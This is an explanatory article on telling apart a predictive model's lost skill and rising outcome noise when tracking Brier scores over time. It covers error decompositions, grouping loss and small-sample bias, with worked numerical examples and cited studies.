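# Separating model skill from changing outcome noise when tracking forecasts over time

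## What a rising error can mean

Hospitals, lenders and weather services use systems that estimate the probability of a future event, such as a patient developing an infection, a borrower defaulting or rain falling tomorrow. Once the outcomes are known, analysts compare them with the forecasts and average the errors, often by month or year. A rise in the average error can mean that the system has got worse. It can also mean that the events have become harder to predict, so that even the best possible system would have lost accuracy. Meteorologists have worked for decades on separating these two causes, and anyone who uses a predictive model for several years faces the same problem.

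If a risk model's Brier score was 0.17 last year and is 0.21 this year, its error has risen by nearly a quarter. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The model's owner could retrain it, look for a fault in the data feed, switch it off or leave it alone, and the sensible choice depends on why the score rose.

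Banks routinely face this question, because a large enough fall in a credit model's ability to separate good borrowers from bad ones triggers a formal review. Wang (2026) observes in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* that validators often conduct these reviews ad hoc, using their own judgement. Depending on the explanation, the appropriate response can range "from no action to model redevelopment".

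### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast is an estimate p, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to game the existing scoring systems. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to misstate their beliefs. He added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. The ten forecasts in his example scored 0.19, which would now be 0.095.

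Brier wanted a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a score a *proper scoring rule*. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 and states 0.3, she expects a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. She expects 0.25 if she states 0.5, and 0.30 if she states 0. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. Her expected absolute error is 0.42 if she states 0.3 but only 0.30 if she states 0.

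Two other proper scores are common. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score, used for quantities such as temperature, adds up the Brier scores for whether the quantity exceeds each possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat all proper scores as rewards, so higher values are better. Most later authors flip the sign and treat them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

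### Excess error and irreducible error

Let x be the model's inputs for a case, such as a patient's age and test results. Let q_t(x) be the true probability of the event at time t for cases with inputs x, meaning the fraction of a very large number of such cases in which the event would happen. Let p(x) be the model's forecast of that probability.

For a single case, write p and q for short. With probability q the event happens and the forecast costs (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the forecast costs p². The expected cost is therefore

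q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

In the expanded form the terms in p²q cancel, which leaves

p² − 2pq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² gives a perfect square and a remainder:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The average over all the cases that the model scores at time t is then

**expected Brier score = E[(p − q_t)²] + E[q_t(1 − q_t)].**

The first term is the *excess error*, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the true probability q. The second term is the *irreducible error*, or outcome noise, which would remain even with the best possible forecast from the same inputs x. For cases with the same inputs, it peaks at 0.25, when the event is as likely as not, and is zero when the inputs determine the outcome. The irreducible error does not depend on p. Webster points out in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* that this also explains why the score is proper, since the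 forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The decomposition requires p to depend only on x. If a doctor adjusts the forecasts after talking to the patient, x must also include whatever she learned.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a version of the split for any proper score, not just squared error. It further divides the excess into calibration error (stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies) and information that the model had in its inputs but lost in producing its forecast. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the excess "epistemic loss".

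Because of the second term, comparing Brier scores on different events is a poor way to tell who forecasts better. In Webster's example, one forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to heads on one coin toss, and another gives 0.25 to two heads on two tosses. Neither forecast could be improved, but their expected scores are 0.25 and 0.1875. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from distinct sets of situations confounds "intrinsic predictability and predictive performance". This applies to comparing last year's scores with this year's, because the cases are different.

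Two kinds of case are enough to reproduce the score of 0.17. The true probability of the event is 0.1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the model's forecasts match these probabilities exactly. The irreducible error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in group A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in group B. With half the cases in each group, the average error is 0.17, and none of it is excess.

### Irreducible relative to which inputs?

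Suppose group B consists of two equal halves, with event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a new blood test tells them apart. A model with access to the test can forecast 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers its expected error in group B from 0.25 to 0.09. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the same probabilities to show that a constant forecast of 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated even though the information it loses adds 0.16 to the expected error.

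The old model, which still forecasts 0.5, now has an excess error of 0.16 in group B if the analyst counts the test among the inputs, and none if she does not. Its forecasts, the outcomes and the score are the same either way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the same point with two classes of points that overlap when plotted along one feature but separate when a second is added. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance therefore depends on which inputs are considered.

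Useful inputs lower the noise on average, but they can make an individual case noisier. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the example of a property that looks almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the chance of a sale towards 0.5, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

The list of inputs therefore has to stay fixed while a model is tracked over time. If a laboratory stops running a test that the model relied on, the lost accuracy counts as excess error if the list still includes the test, and as irreducible error if it doesn't. Either choice is defensible, but switching partway through a series would make the two kinds of error appear to change when only the list had changed.

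### Six causes of a rise

**The system itself changed or broke.** Here p changes while q stays the same, so the whole rise is excess error. A software update that made every forecast in the two-group example 0.2 too high would add 0.2² = 0.04 to the score, raising it from 0.17 to 0.21.

**The relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, and the model is out of date.** Here p stays the same while q moves away from it. Excess error rises, but irreducible error can rise or fall. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in group A and from 0.5 to 0.9 in group B, the score is again 0.21, of which 0.085 is excess error. Irreducible error has fallen from 0.17 to 0.125, so events became more predictable even though the model's score got worse.

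**Harder cases arrived.** The model and the true probabilities stay the same for each kind of case, and only the mix changes. If group B grows from half of the cases to three quarters, the score rises to 0.21, and all of the rise is irreducible. Excess error would also rise if the added cases were of a kind that the model had always handled badly. The mix can change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis warning model around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could account for the higher share. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown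 whether the model's error rose.

**Outcomes became noisier at fixed inputs.** The spread of a quantity such as temperature can widen while its average stays the same. But the noise in a yes-or-no event, q(1 − q), depends only on q, so it can grow only if q moves towards 0.5. A model that was right before is then slightly wrong as well. If the true probability in group A goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the score is again 0.21. Of this, 0.205 is irreducible, so retraining could lower the score by at most the 0.005 excess.

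**The recording of outcomes changed.** These calculations treat the recorded outcomes as the truth, but even rain gauges have errors. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather-forecast evaluators, concedes in its guide that most of the time "we ignore the errors in the observational data", which is tolerable while those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. Suppose a new records system gets one outcome in eight wrong at random. The recorded rate of the event rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in group A and stays at 0.5 in group B, where the mistakes cancel. The score is 0.21, and the identity, applied to the recorded outcomes, again gives 0.205 and 0.005, even though the model's forecasts still match the true rates of the event.

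Medical coding provides a real example. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a model trained on data up to 2013 and not updated afterwards. The model's ability to rank patients by risk declined slowly, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015. This was around the switch to the next edition of the international diagnosis codes, when the recorded rates of some important diseases changed abruptly. However, diagnosis codes can be used in a model's inputs as well as its outcomes, so the drop can't be attributed to relabelled outcomes alone.

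The error can rise by **chance**, because the identity describes expected scores and an observed average varies around its expectation. With 25 cases in each group, five events in group A instead of the expected two or three are enough to raise the score to 0.21, which happens about one year in ten even when nothing is wrong. With 500 cases in each group, a chance increase of that size is practically impossible.

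| What happened | Cases in A / B | Forecast in A / B | True probability in A / B | Excess error | Irreducible error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% / 50% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fault in the system | 50% / 50% | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Relationship moved | 50% / 50% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| Harder cases | 25% / 75% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
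| Noisier outcomes in A | 50% / 50% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| One outcome in eight misrecorded | 50% / 50% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 (as recorded) | 0.005 | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| Chance, 50 cases | 50% / 50% | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 expected, 0.21 observed |

In practice, a rising error seldom has only one cause. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) note in *Why did the Model Fail?* that data quality, the mix of inputs and the relationship between inputs and outcome may all shift at once.

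### From "the error rose" to "the model got worse"

A rising error shows that a model has lost skill only if several premises hold. The expected error must have risen, not just the average error in one batch of cases. The recorded outcomes must also mean the same thing in both years. Otherwise, the comparison is between forecasts of two different events.

Concluding that a model has lost skill also requires that the irreducible error has not risen enough to explain the change. People overlook this premise most often. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that, in the risk algorithm the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally, the share of patients correctly flagged as high-risk fell from 1.8% to 1.4% over several years. A worse ranking of patients would produce such a fall, but so would a decline in the number of events, even if the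 ranking were as good as before.

Ignoring this premise can also lead to choosing the wrong model. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with two candidate models and two populations, one noise-free and one very noisy. The noisy population dominates the raw errors, although neither model can reduce that noise. The model with the lower worst-case raw error has an excess error of 0.21 in one of the populations, while the other model's excess error is never above 0.03.

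Even if all of that holds and the excess error has gone up, the model has got worse only if its excess error has risen on particular kinds of case. The overall figure can also rise because the model is handling more of the cases it was always bad at, even though it does no worse on any of them. A frozen model, meaning a version that nobody has changed, can get worse only because the world has changed and its forecasts no longer fit as well. That is a good reason to retrain it rather than look for a bug.

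### Why one series of errors cannot settle it

Each year gives one score but has two unknowns, irreducible error and excess error. This year's score of 0.21 is compatible with any irreducible error from 0 to 0.21, with excess error making up the rest, and last year's 0.17 can be split in the same way. The model may even have improved, because excess error could have fallen from 0.07 to 0.02 while irreducible error rose from 0.10 to 0.19. A longer series does not help, because each additional score brings two more unknowns.

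A flat error series is no more informative than a rising one. The model's forecast of 0.5 in group B gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The true probability there could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9 without affecting the score, even though the excess error would rise from 0 to 0.16.

Telling these causes apart requires evidence from outside the error series. The first place to look is the record of inputs, forecast and outcome for each case. With enough cases, these records would reveal the faulty forecasts, the changed mix and the changed relationship in the two-group example. They would not separate noisier outcomes from misrecorded ones, since those two rows of the table produce identical data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method with the same limit, which splits a loss of accuracy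 between changed inputs and a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. The paper lists both new measurement errors and new user behaviour as causes of a changed relationship, and an out-of-date model and noisier outcomes both fall into that category.

Learning more requires checking the outcomes themselves. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that measuring label noise directly takes a special arrangement, such as measuring the same case repeatedly or having several people label it independently. A second forecast of the same outcomes (a reference forecast) also provides evidence, because it should get worse too if the events became harder to predict. Another test is to refit the model to recent data, which should regain the lost accuracy if the old model was merely out of date.

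The base rate of an outcome can sometimes show that noise does not explain a rising error. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tracked a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection at the University of Michigan. The model's Brier score rose from 0.163 in 2019–20 to 0.189 in 2020–21. Only 0.6% to 0.7% of hospital stays involved the infection, and forecasting that base rate for every stay would score about 0.007. The best possible forecast cannot do worse than that, so irreducible error was at most 0.007 in either year and cannot explain a rise of 0.026. Nearly all of the error in both years was above the irreducible level. One reason is that the study used the highest daily risk estimate for each stay, which pushes the forecasts upward.

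The team then ran the second year's patients through the first year's data pipeline, and the model scored 0.186. About 0.023 of the rise therefore came with the new year's patients and clinical practice, and 0.003 with the live data feed. Discrimination, the model's ability to rank infected patients above the rest, also fell, more because of the feed than the change of year, though the fall was small enough to be chance. Rerunning the old pipeline could not show how much of the 0.023 was due to different patients and how much to different care, and the second year was in the middle of a pandemic.

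## Splitting a score into calibration, discrimination and outcome uncertainty

Anyone who has kept a model's forecasts and the outcomes can divide its Brier score into three parts, without knowing the true probabilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the division in 1973, and it has become a standard tool in weather forecasting:

**Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.**

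*Calibration error* is the loss that arises when stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies. *Discrimination* measures how far the forecasts sort cases into groups with different event frequencies. It has a minus sign because good sorting lowers the score. *Outcome uncertainty* is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened. Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, so in his usage a high "reliability" means poor calibration.

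Outcome uncertainty does not depend on the model, but it can rise without outcomes becoming harder to predict, and the rest of the score can rise without the model getting worse.

### Deriving the three terms

Suppose the model issues only a few distinct forecasts. Take the n_k cases that received the forecast P_k, and let f_k be the share of them in which the event happened. Their average squared error is

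f_k(1 − P_k)² + (1 − f_k)P_k² = (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

This is the same algebra that separated excess from irreducible error, with an observed frequency in place of the true probability. Averaging over all N cases gives

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) f_k(1 − f_k).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the score the model would have had if each forecast had equaled the frequency observed among the cases that received it.

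Now give every case the base rate ō instead. That forecast scores ō(1 − ō), and the same algebra splits its score into

ō(1 − ō) = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)² + Σ (n_k/N) f_k(1 − f_k).

The last sum appears in both equations. Eliminating it leaves Murphy's result:

**Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).**

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms can be calculated from the scores of three sets of forecasts on the same outcomes: the forecasts as issued, the recalibrated forecasts (each replaced by how often the event occurred when that forecast was given) and the base rate used as the forecast every time. Calibration error is the issued score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and outcome uncertainty is the base-rate score itself. Murphy's derivation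 was longer and used quadratic equations and geometry.

### Four ways to reach 0.21

In the two-group example, half the cases have a true probability of 0.1 and half have 0.5. The model forecasts both probabilities correctly, so its calibration error is 0. The base rate is 0.3, which makes outcome uncertainty 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each group's event frequency differs from the base rate by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Ignoring chance variation in the outcomes, the score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

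Four quite different changes would each raise it to 0.21.

| Situation | Forecast in A / B | True probability in A / B | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Harder mix (75% in B) | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Noisier outcomes, refitted model | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
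| Broken input | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Miscalibration | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Miscalibration is the easiest cause to recognise. In this case, a fault has added 0.2 to every forecast, so the whole rise in the score appears as calibration error and discrimination is unchanged. Subtracting 0.2 from each forecast would bring the score back to 0.17.

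With the harder mix, the base rate rises to 0.4 and outcome uncertainty to 0.24, while discrimination falls to 0.03 because fewer cases belong to the easy group. The three terms do not prove that the mix changed, because two equal groups with true probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.57, correctly forecast, would give the same terms. The analyst can distinguish these cases by looking at the forecasts themselves, since a changed mix would produce more forecasts of 0.5.

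The remaining two changes are the troublesome ones. In the noisier world, the inputs no longer carry any information about the outcome. Every case now has a true probability of 0.3, and the team has refitted the model, which forecasts 0.3 for every case. If the team had kept the old model, its forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 would have scored 0.25, with a calibration error of 0.04. In the broken-input world, the true probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.5, but a data feed has failed, so the model can no longer tell the groups apart and forecasts the average for every case.

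Both worlds give 0 − 0 + 0.21. No other summary of the forecasts and outcomes could tell them apart, because in both worlds every forecast is 0.3 and the event follows 30% of the time. Repairing the feed would lower the score by 0.04 in one world, while in the other the team could not lower it using the existing inputs. To distinguish the two, the team needs the inputs as well as the forecasts. For instance, it could train a second model on the inputs and check whether that model scores better.

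The broken input does not show up in the calibration error here because the model's fallback happens to equal the base rate. If the software had filled in the missing input with a value typical of group B, everyone would have received a forecast of 0.5, and the calibration error would have been 0.04.

### Outcome uncertainty is not irreducible error

The uncertainty term is ō(1 − ō), so it depends only on the base rate, ō. It is about 0.01 when the event happens in 1% of cases, 0.09 at 10% and 0.21 at 30%, and it peaks at 0.25 at 50%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, write that the term measures "the inherent difficulty of the prediction problem", but this is true only for a forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, more exactly describes the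 term as reflecting how well the overall event probability forecasts random draws from itself.

Irreducible error, by contrast, depends on how much the inputs reveal about each case. The two quantities are related by

outcome uncertainty = irreducible error + variance of the true probabilities.

If the inputs show exactly which 30% of cases will have the event, outcome uncertainty is 0.21 and irreducible error is zero. If every case instead has a 0.3 probability of the event, both are 0.21.

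Irreducible error and outcome uncertainty can move in opposite directions. In the earlier scenario where the true probabilities rose to 0.2 and 0.9, irreducible error fell from 0.17 to 0.125, so the year was easier to forecast. But the base rate rose from 0.3 to 0.55, which raised outcome uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.2475. An analyst who used outcome uncertainty to measure difficulty would wrongly conclude that the year was harder.

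Outcome uncertainty is still useful as an upper bound on irreducible error. The recalibrated score, which is outcome uncertainty minus discrimination, is a tighter bound. In the starting example it equals the irreducible error, 0.17. In the broken-input case it is 0.21, while the irreducible error is still 0.17.

When events are rare, outcome uncertainty is low and discrimination cannot exceed it, so a large change in the Brier score must come mostly from calibration error. For the Michigan hospital-infection model, outcome uncertainty was only about 0.007, which means calibration error was within 0.007 of the Brier score in both years. The score rose by 0.026, so calibration error must have risen by at least 0.019.

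### Loss hidden among cases with equal forecasts

What separates the broken-input case from the noisier one is that its forecast of 0.3 lumps together cases with different true probabilities. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting loss *grouping loss*. They observed that the established decompositions did not refer to the error of the best possible model, and they proposed one that does:

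**Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible error.**

For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same forecast. It is also the difference between the recalibrated score and the irreducible error. The excess error is the sum of grouping loss and calibration error.

| Situation | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible error | Brier score |
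|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Harder mix | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Noisier outcomes, refitted model | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Broken input | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Miscalibration | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The broken input now stands out, as long as it stays on the list of inputs that defines irreducible error. But the harder mix and the noisier outcomes now look the same, whereas Murphy's terms separated them, so it is useful to look at both splits.

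In an example from Kull and Flach, a model forecasts eight cases using only one of two available features. It forecasts 0.9 for four of the cases. Given the ignored feature, two of those four were certain to have the event and the other two had a 50% chance of it. On the scale used here, the model's score of 0.25 consists of 0.031 calibration error, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible error. Murphy's outcome uncertainty for the same data is 0.234.

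Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that recalibration, which adjusts a forecast based on its value alone, can remove only calibration error. Lowering grouping loss requires a model that makes better use of its inputs, and lowering irreducible error requires better inputs. In their simulations with known true probabilities, recalibration brought calibration error close to zero and left grouping loss essentially unchanged. Coarsening the forecasts to a few values increased grouping loss, and giving the model a second input reduced it substantially.

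### Estimating the terms: the trouble with bins

Murphy's formula needs many cases for each distinct forecast, but most models give nearly every case a different forecast. When every forecast is unique, each observed frequency comes from a single case and is therefore 0 or 1, so recalibrating the forecasts to match these frequencies makes them perfect. The whole Brier score then counts as calibration error, and discrimination equals outcome uncertainty, regardless of the model's skill.

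The usual way around this is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat all the forecasts in a bin as the same. The results can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan examined rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger, using reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. For one of the forecasting methods, using 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins produced drastically different diagrams.

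Wide bins can also hide discrimination and miscalibration. If the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 from the starting example share a bin, both become 0.3. The terms are then 0 − 0 + 0.21, the same as if an input had broken, even though the model is working perfectly and its actual score is 0.17. The totals differ because, as Siegert explains, the binned terms describe the bin averages, which are a different set of forecasts with their own score. If the model had instead forecast 0.2 and 0.4 where the true probabilities were 0.1 and 0.5, its calibration error would be 0.01, but a shared bin would give 0 because the average forecast and the average frequency would both be 0.3.

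With narrower bins, the sum of the terms is often close to the true score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) sorts ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden into ten bins and gets terms that add up to 0.0875, compared with a true score of 0.0868. Calculating the terms directly from score differences, without averaging the forecasts in each bin, makes them add up to the score exactly.

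The analyst must still choose how to recalibrate, and with few cases that choice can change the results noticeably. Siegert's paper on simplifying the decomposition uses 27 years of forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. With five bins, calibration error is 0.022 and discrimination is 0.125. With a smooth logistic curve instead, they are 0.010 and 0.113. Calibration error falls by more than half even though the forecasts and their overall score of 0.139 are the same. Anyone comparing two years should therefore use the same method for both, including the same bins if the method uses them.

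### Bias in small samples

Even with sensible bins, small samples bias the terms. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012), the standard formulas overestimate calibration error, underestimate outcome uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate discrimination.

The reason is that observed frequencies scatter around the true probabilities. A forecast of 0.1 may be exactly right, but among 25 cases the event cannot happen two and a half times. The formula squares the gap between forecast and frequency, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. With 25 cases in each group of the starting example, the terms come out on average as

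0.0068 − 0.0434 + 0.2066 = 0.17.

The total is right, but a perfectly calibrated model appears to have some calibration error. With 500 cases in each group, this apparent error shrinks to 0.0003. A hospital that scores fewer patients this year than last could therefore see its apparent calibration error rise even if neither the model nor the patients changed.

Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be entirely free of bias, but they offer a correction that removes much of it. It subtracts

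(1/N) Σ [n_k/(n_k − 1)] f_k(1 − f_k)

from both calibration error and discrimination, with the sum running over bins that hold at least two cases. It then adds ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1) to both discrimination and outcome uncertainty. The adjustments cancel in the total, so the score itself does not change.

Siegert tested the correction on simulated forecasts for which he knew the true value of each term. He drew 100 samples of 250 forecasts each. The standard formula overestimated calibration error by 0.0032 on average, where the true value was 0.034. The corrected formula underestimated it by 0.0012, about as much as chance could produce with 100 samples. For discrimination, the correction reduced the absolute value of the average error from 0.0032 to 0.0003.

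The bias can matter even in a long record when the model is well calibrated. For the Dresden forecasts, which cover more than 3,600 days, the correction cuts calibration error from 0.0009 to 0.0004, so over half of the apparent miscalibration came from the formula's bias. Discrimination barely changes, from 0.0542 to 0.0537. A corrected term can be negative, even though true calibration error and discrimination cannot. A negative value is best interpreted as a sign that the term is too small to measure with the available data.

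### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid hand-picked bins by assuming that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Their method, CORP, uses *isotonic regression* to find the recalibrated probabilities that best fit the outcomes under that assumption.

Suppose a model issues forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the outcomes in that order are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Recalibration starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event frequency than the next one up, the two merge and take their combined event frequency. The second outcome (1) exceeds the third (0), so those cases merge at 0.5. That exceeds the fourth outcome (0), so all three merge at ⅓. The recalibrated forecasts are therefore 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1. The issued forecasts score 0.178, the recalibrated ones score 0.111, and always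 forecasting the base rate scores 0.25. Calibration error is therefore 0.178 − 0.111 = 0.067, and discrimination is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139.

The terms always add up exactly to the score, and neither calibration error nor discrimination can be negative. When a model issues only a few distinct forecast values and the observed frequencies already rise with them, the split is the same as Murphy's.

The two versions give different results when a model ranks cases in the wrong order. Suppose a coding error makes the model forecast 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B. Its score is 0.33. Murphy's formula gives 0.16 − 0.04 + 0.21, where the discrimination term is 0.04 because the forecasts still separate the groups, though in reverse. The isotonic version gives 0.12 − 0 + 0.21, with no discrimination. For monitoring, a sudden loss of discrimination is probably the more helpful alarm, though Murphy's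 version correctly reflects that the information is still there for anyone who reverses the forecasts.

The Niamey forecasts show what the split can reveal:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.266 |
| Reference based on past climate | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
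| Statistical model | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.206 |

The ensemble comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system the paper calls world-leading, but it scored worse than a forecast that used only the season's base rate. Its discrimination was still better than the climate reference's. Much of its problem lay in the probabilities it assigned to wet and dry days, which recalibration can address.

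Isotonic regression still has the small-sample bias because it fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes used to score them. The recalibrated forecasts therefore always score at least as well as the originals, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some calibration error. Fitting the recalibration on separate data avoids this problem, but the recalibrated forecasts may then score worse than the originals. For example, when Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on German credit data, its Brier score stayed at about 0.17 but its log loss worsened from 0.52 to 0.63. In such cases, Siegert suggests keeping the original forecasts and recording a calibration error of zero.

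### Estimating grouping loss

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration error because it depends on the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) introduces a method for estimating a lower bound. The method uses a decision tree to divide cases with similar forecasts into regions according to their inputs. If the event is more common in one region than in another, the model has given similar forecasts to cases it could have distinguished. For example, if cases with a forecast of 0.7 split into two equally sized regions with event frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among those cases is at least 0.01.

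The tree can fit noise, so the method fits it on one part of the data and measures the frequencies on another. The method also subtracts the spread that chance alone would produce, and the extra grouping loss that comes from binning cases with different forecasts together.

In the broken-input example, a tree with access to the missing input would split the cases into groups with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.5 and recover the full 0.04. In the noisier world, both groups would have a frequency of 0.3. But the tree needs an intact copy of the input. If the fault also corrupted the stored records, the tree would have nothing to split on, and the estimate would be zero in both worlds.

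Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried the method on 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of them had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. One recalibrated classifier was strongly overconfident on some of the images and underconfident on others, and the errors cancelled on average. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed no sign of grouping loss on the five topics it had trained on, but it did on five new ones.

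This suggests that grouping loss appears when a model is applied to unfamiliar cases, which are also a common reason for its error to rise. A team that checks only calibration could miss it. A low estimate of grouping loss is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better choice of regions might have revealed more of it.

### Other scores and other benchmarks

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper scoring rule splits in the same way as the Brier score, into terms built from entropy and divergence. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The *entropy* of a probability is the expected score from forecasting it when it is correct, and the *divergence* is the extra expected penalty for forecasting a wrong probability instead of the correct one. Outcome uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, discrimination is the average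 divergence of the base rate from the recalibrated forecasts, and calibration error is the average divergence of the issued forecasts from the recalibrated ones. For the Brier score, entropy is p(1 − p) and divergence is a squared difference, which gives Murphy's formula.

Siegert's version requires even less theory. It scores the issued, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts with whatever rule is in use, then takes the differences between those scores. With the log score, written as a loss in natural logarithms, the starting example becomes 0 − 0.102 + 0.611 = 0.509. The noisier-outcome and broken-input cases both become 0 − 0 + 0.611, so switching from the Brier score to the log score does not separate them. The harder mix scores 0.601, slightly better than the other three changes, although the Brier score rated all four alike.

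The scores can disagree far more than that. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a calibration error of 0.007 under the Brier score but an infinite one under the log score, which penalizes a forecast infinitely if it gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. Discrimination was finite under both scores.

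All the flare forecasts covered the same days, so they had the same outcome uncertainty, 0.211, and any difference in score had to come from calibration or discrimination. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin scored 0.021 worse than those from the Royal Observatory of Belgium, and 0.020 of that difference came from calibration error. When one model's scores are compared across two different years, they can also differ because outcome uncertainty changed.

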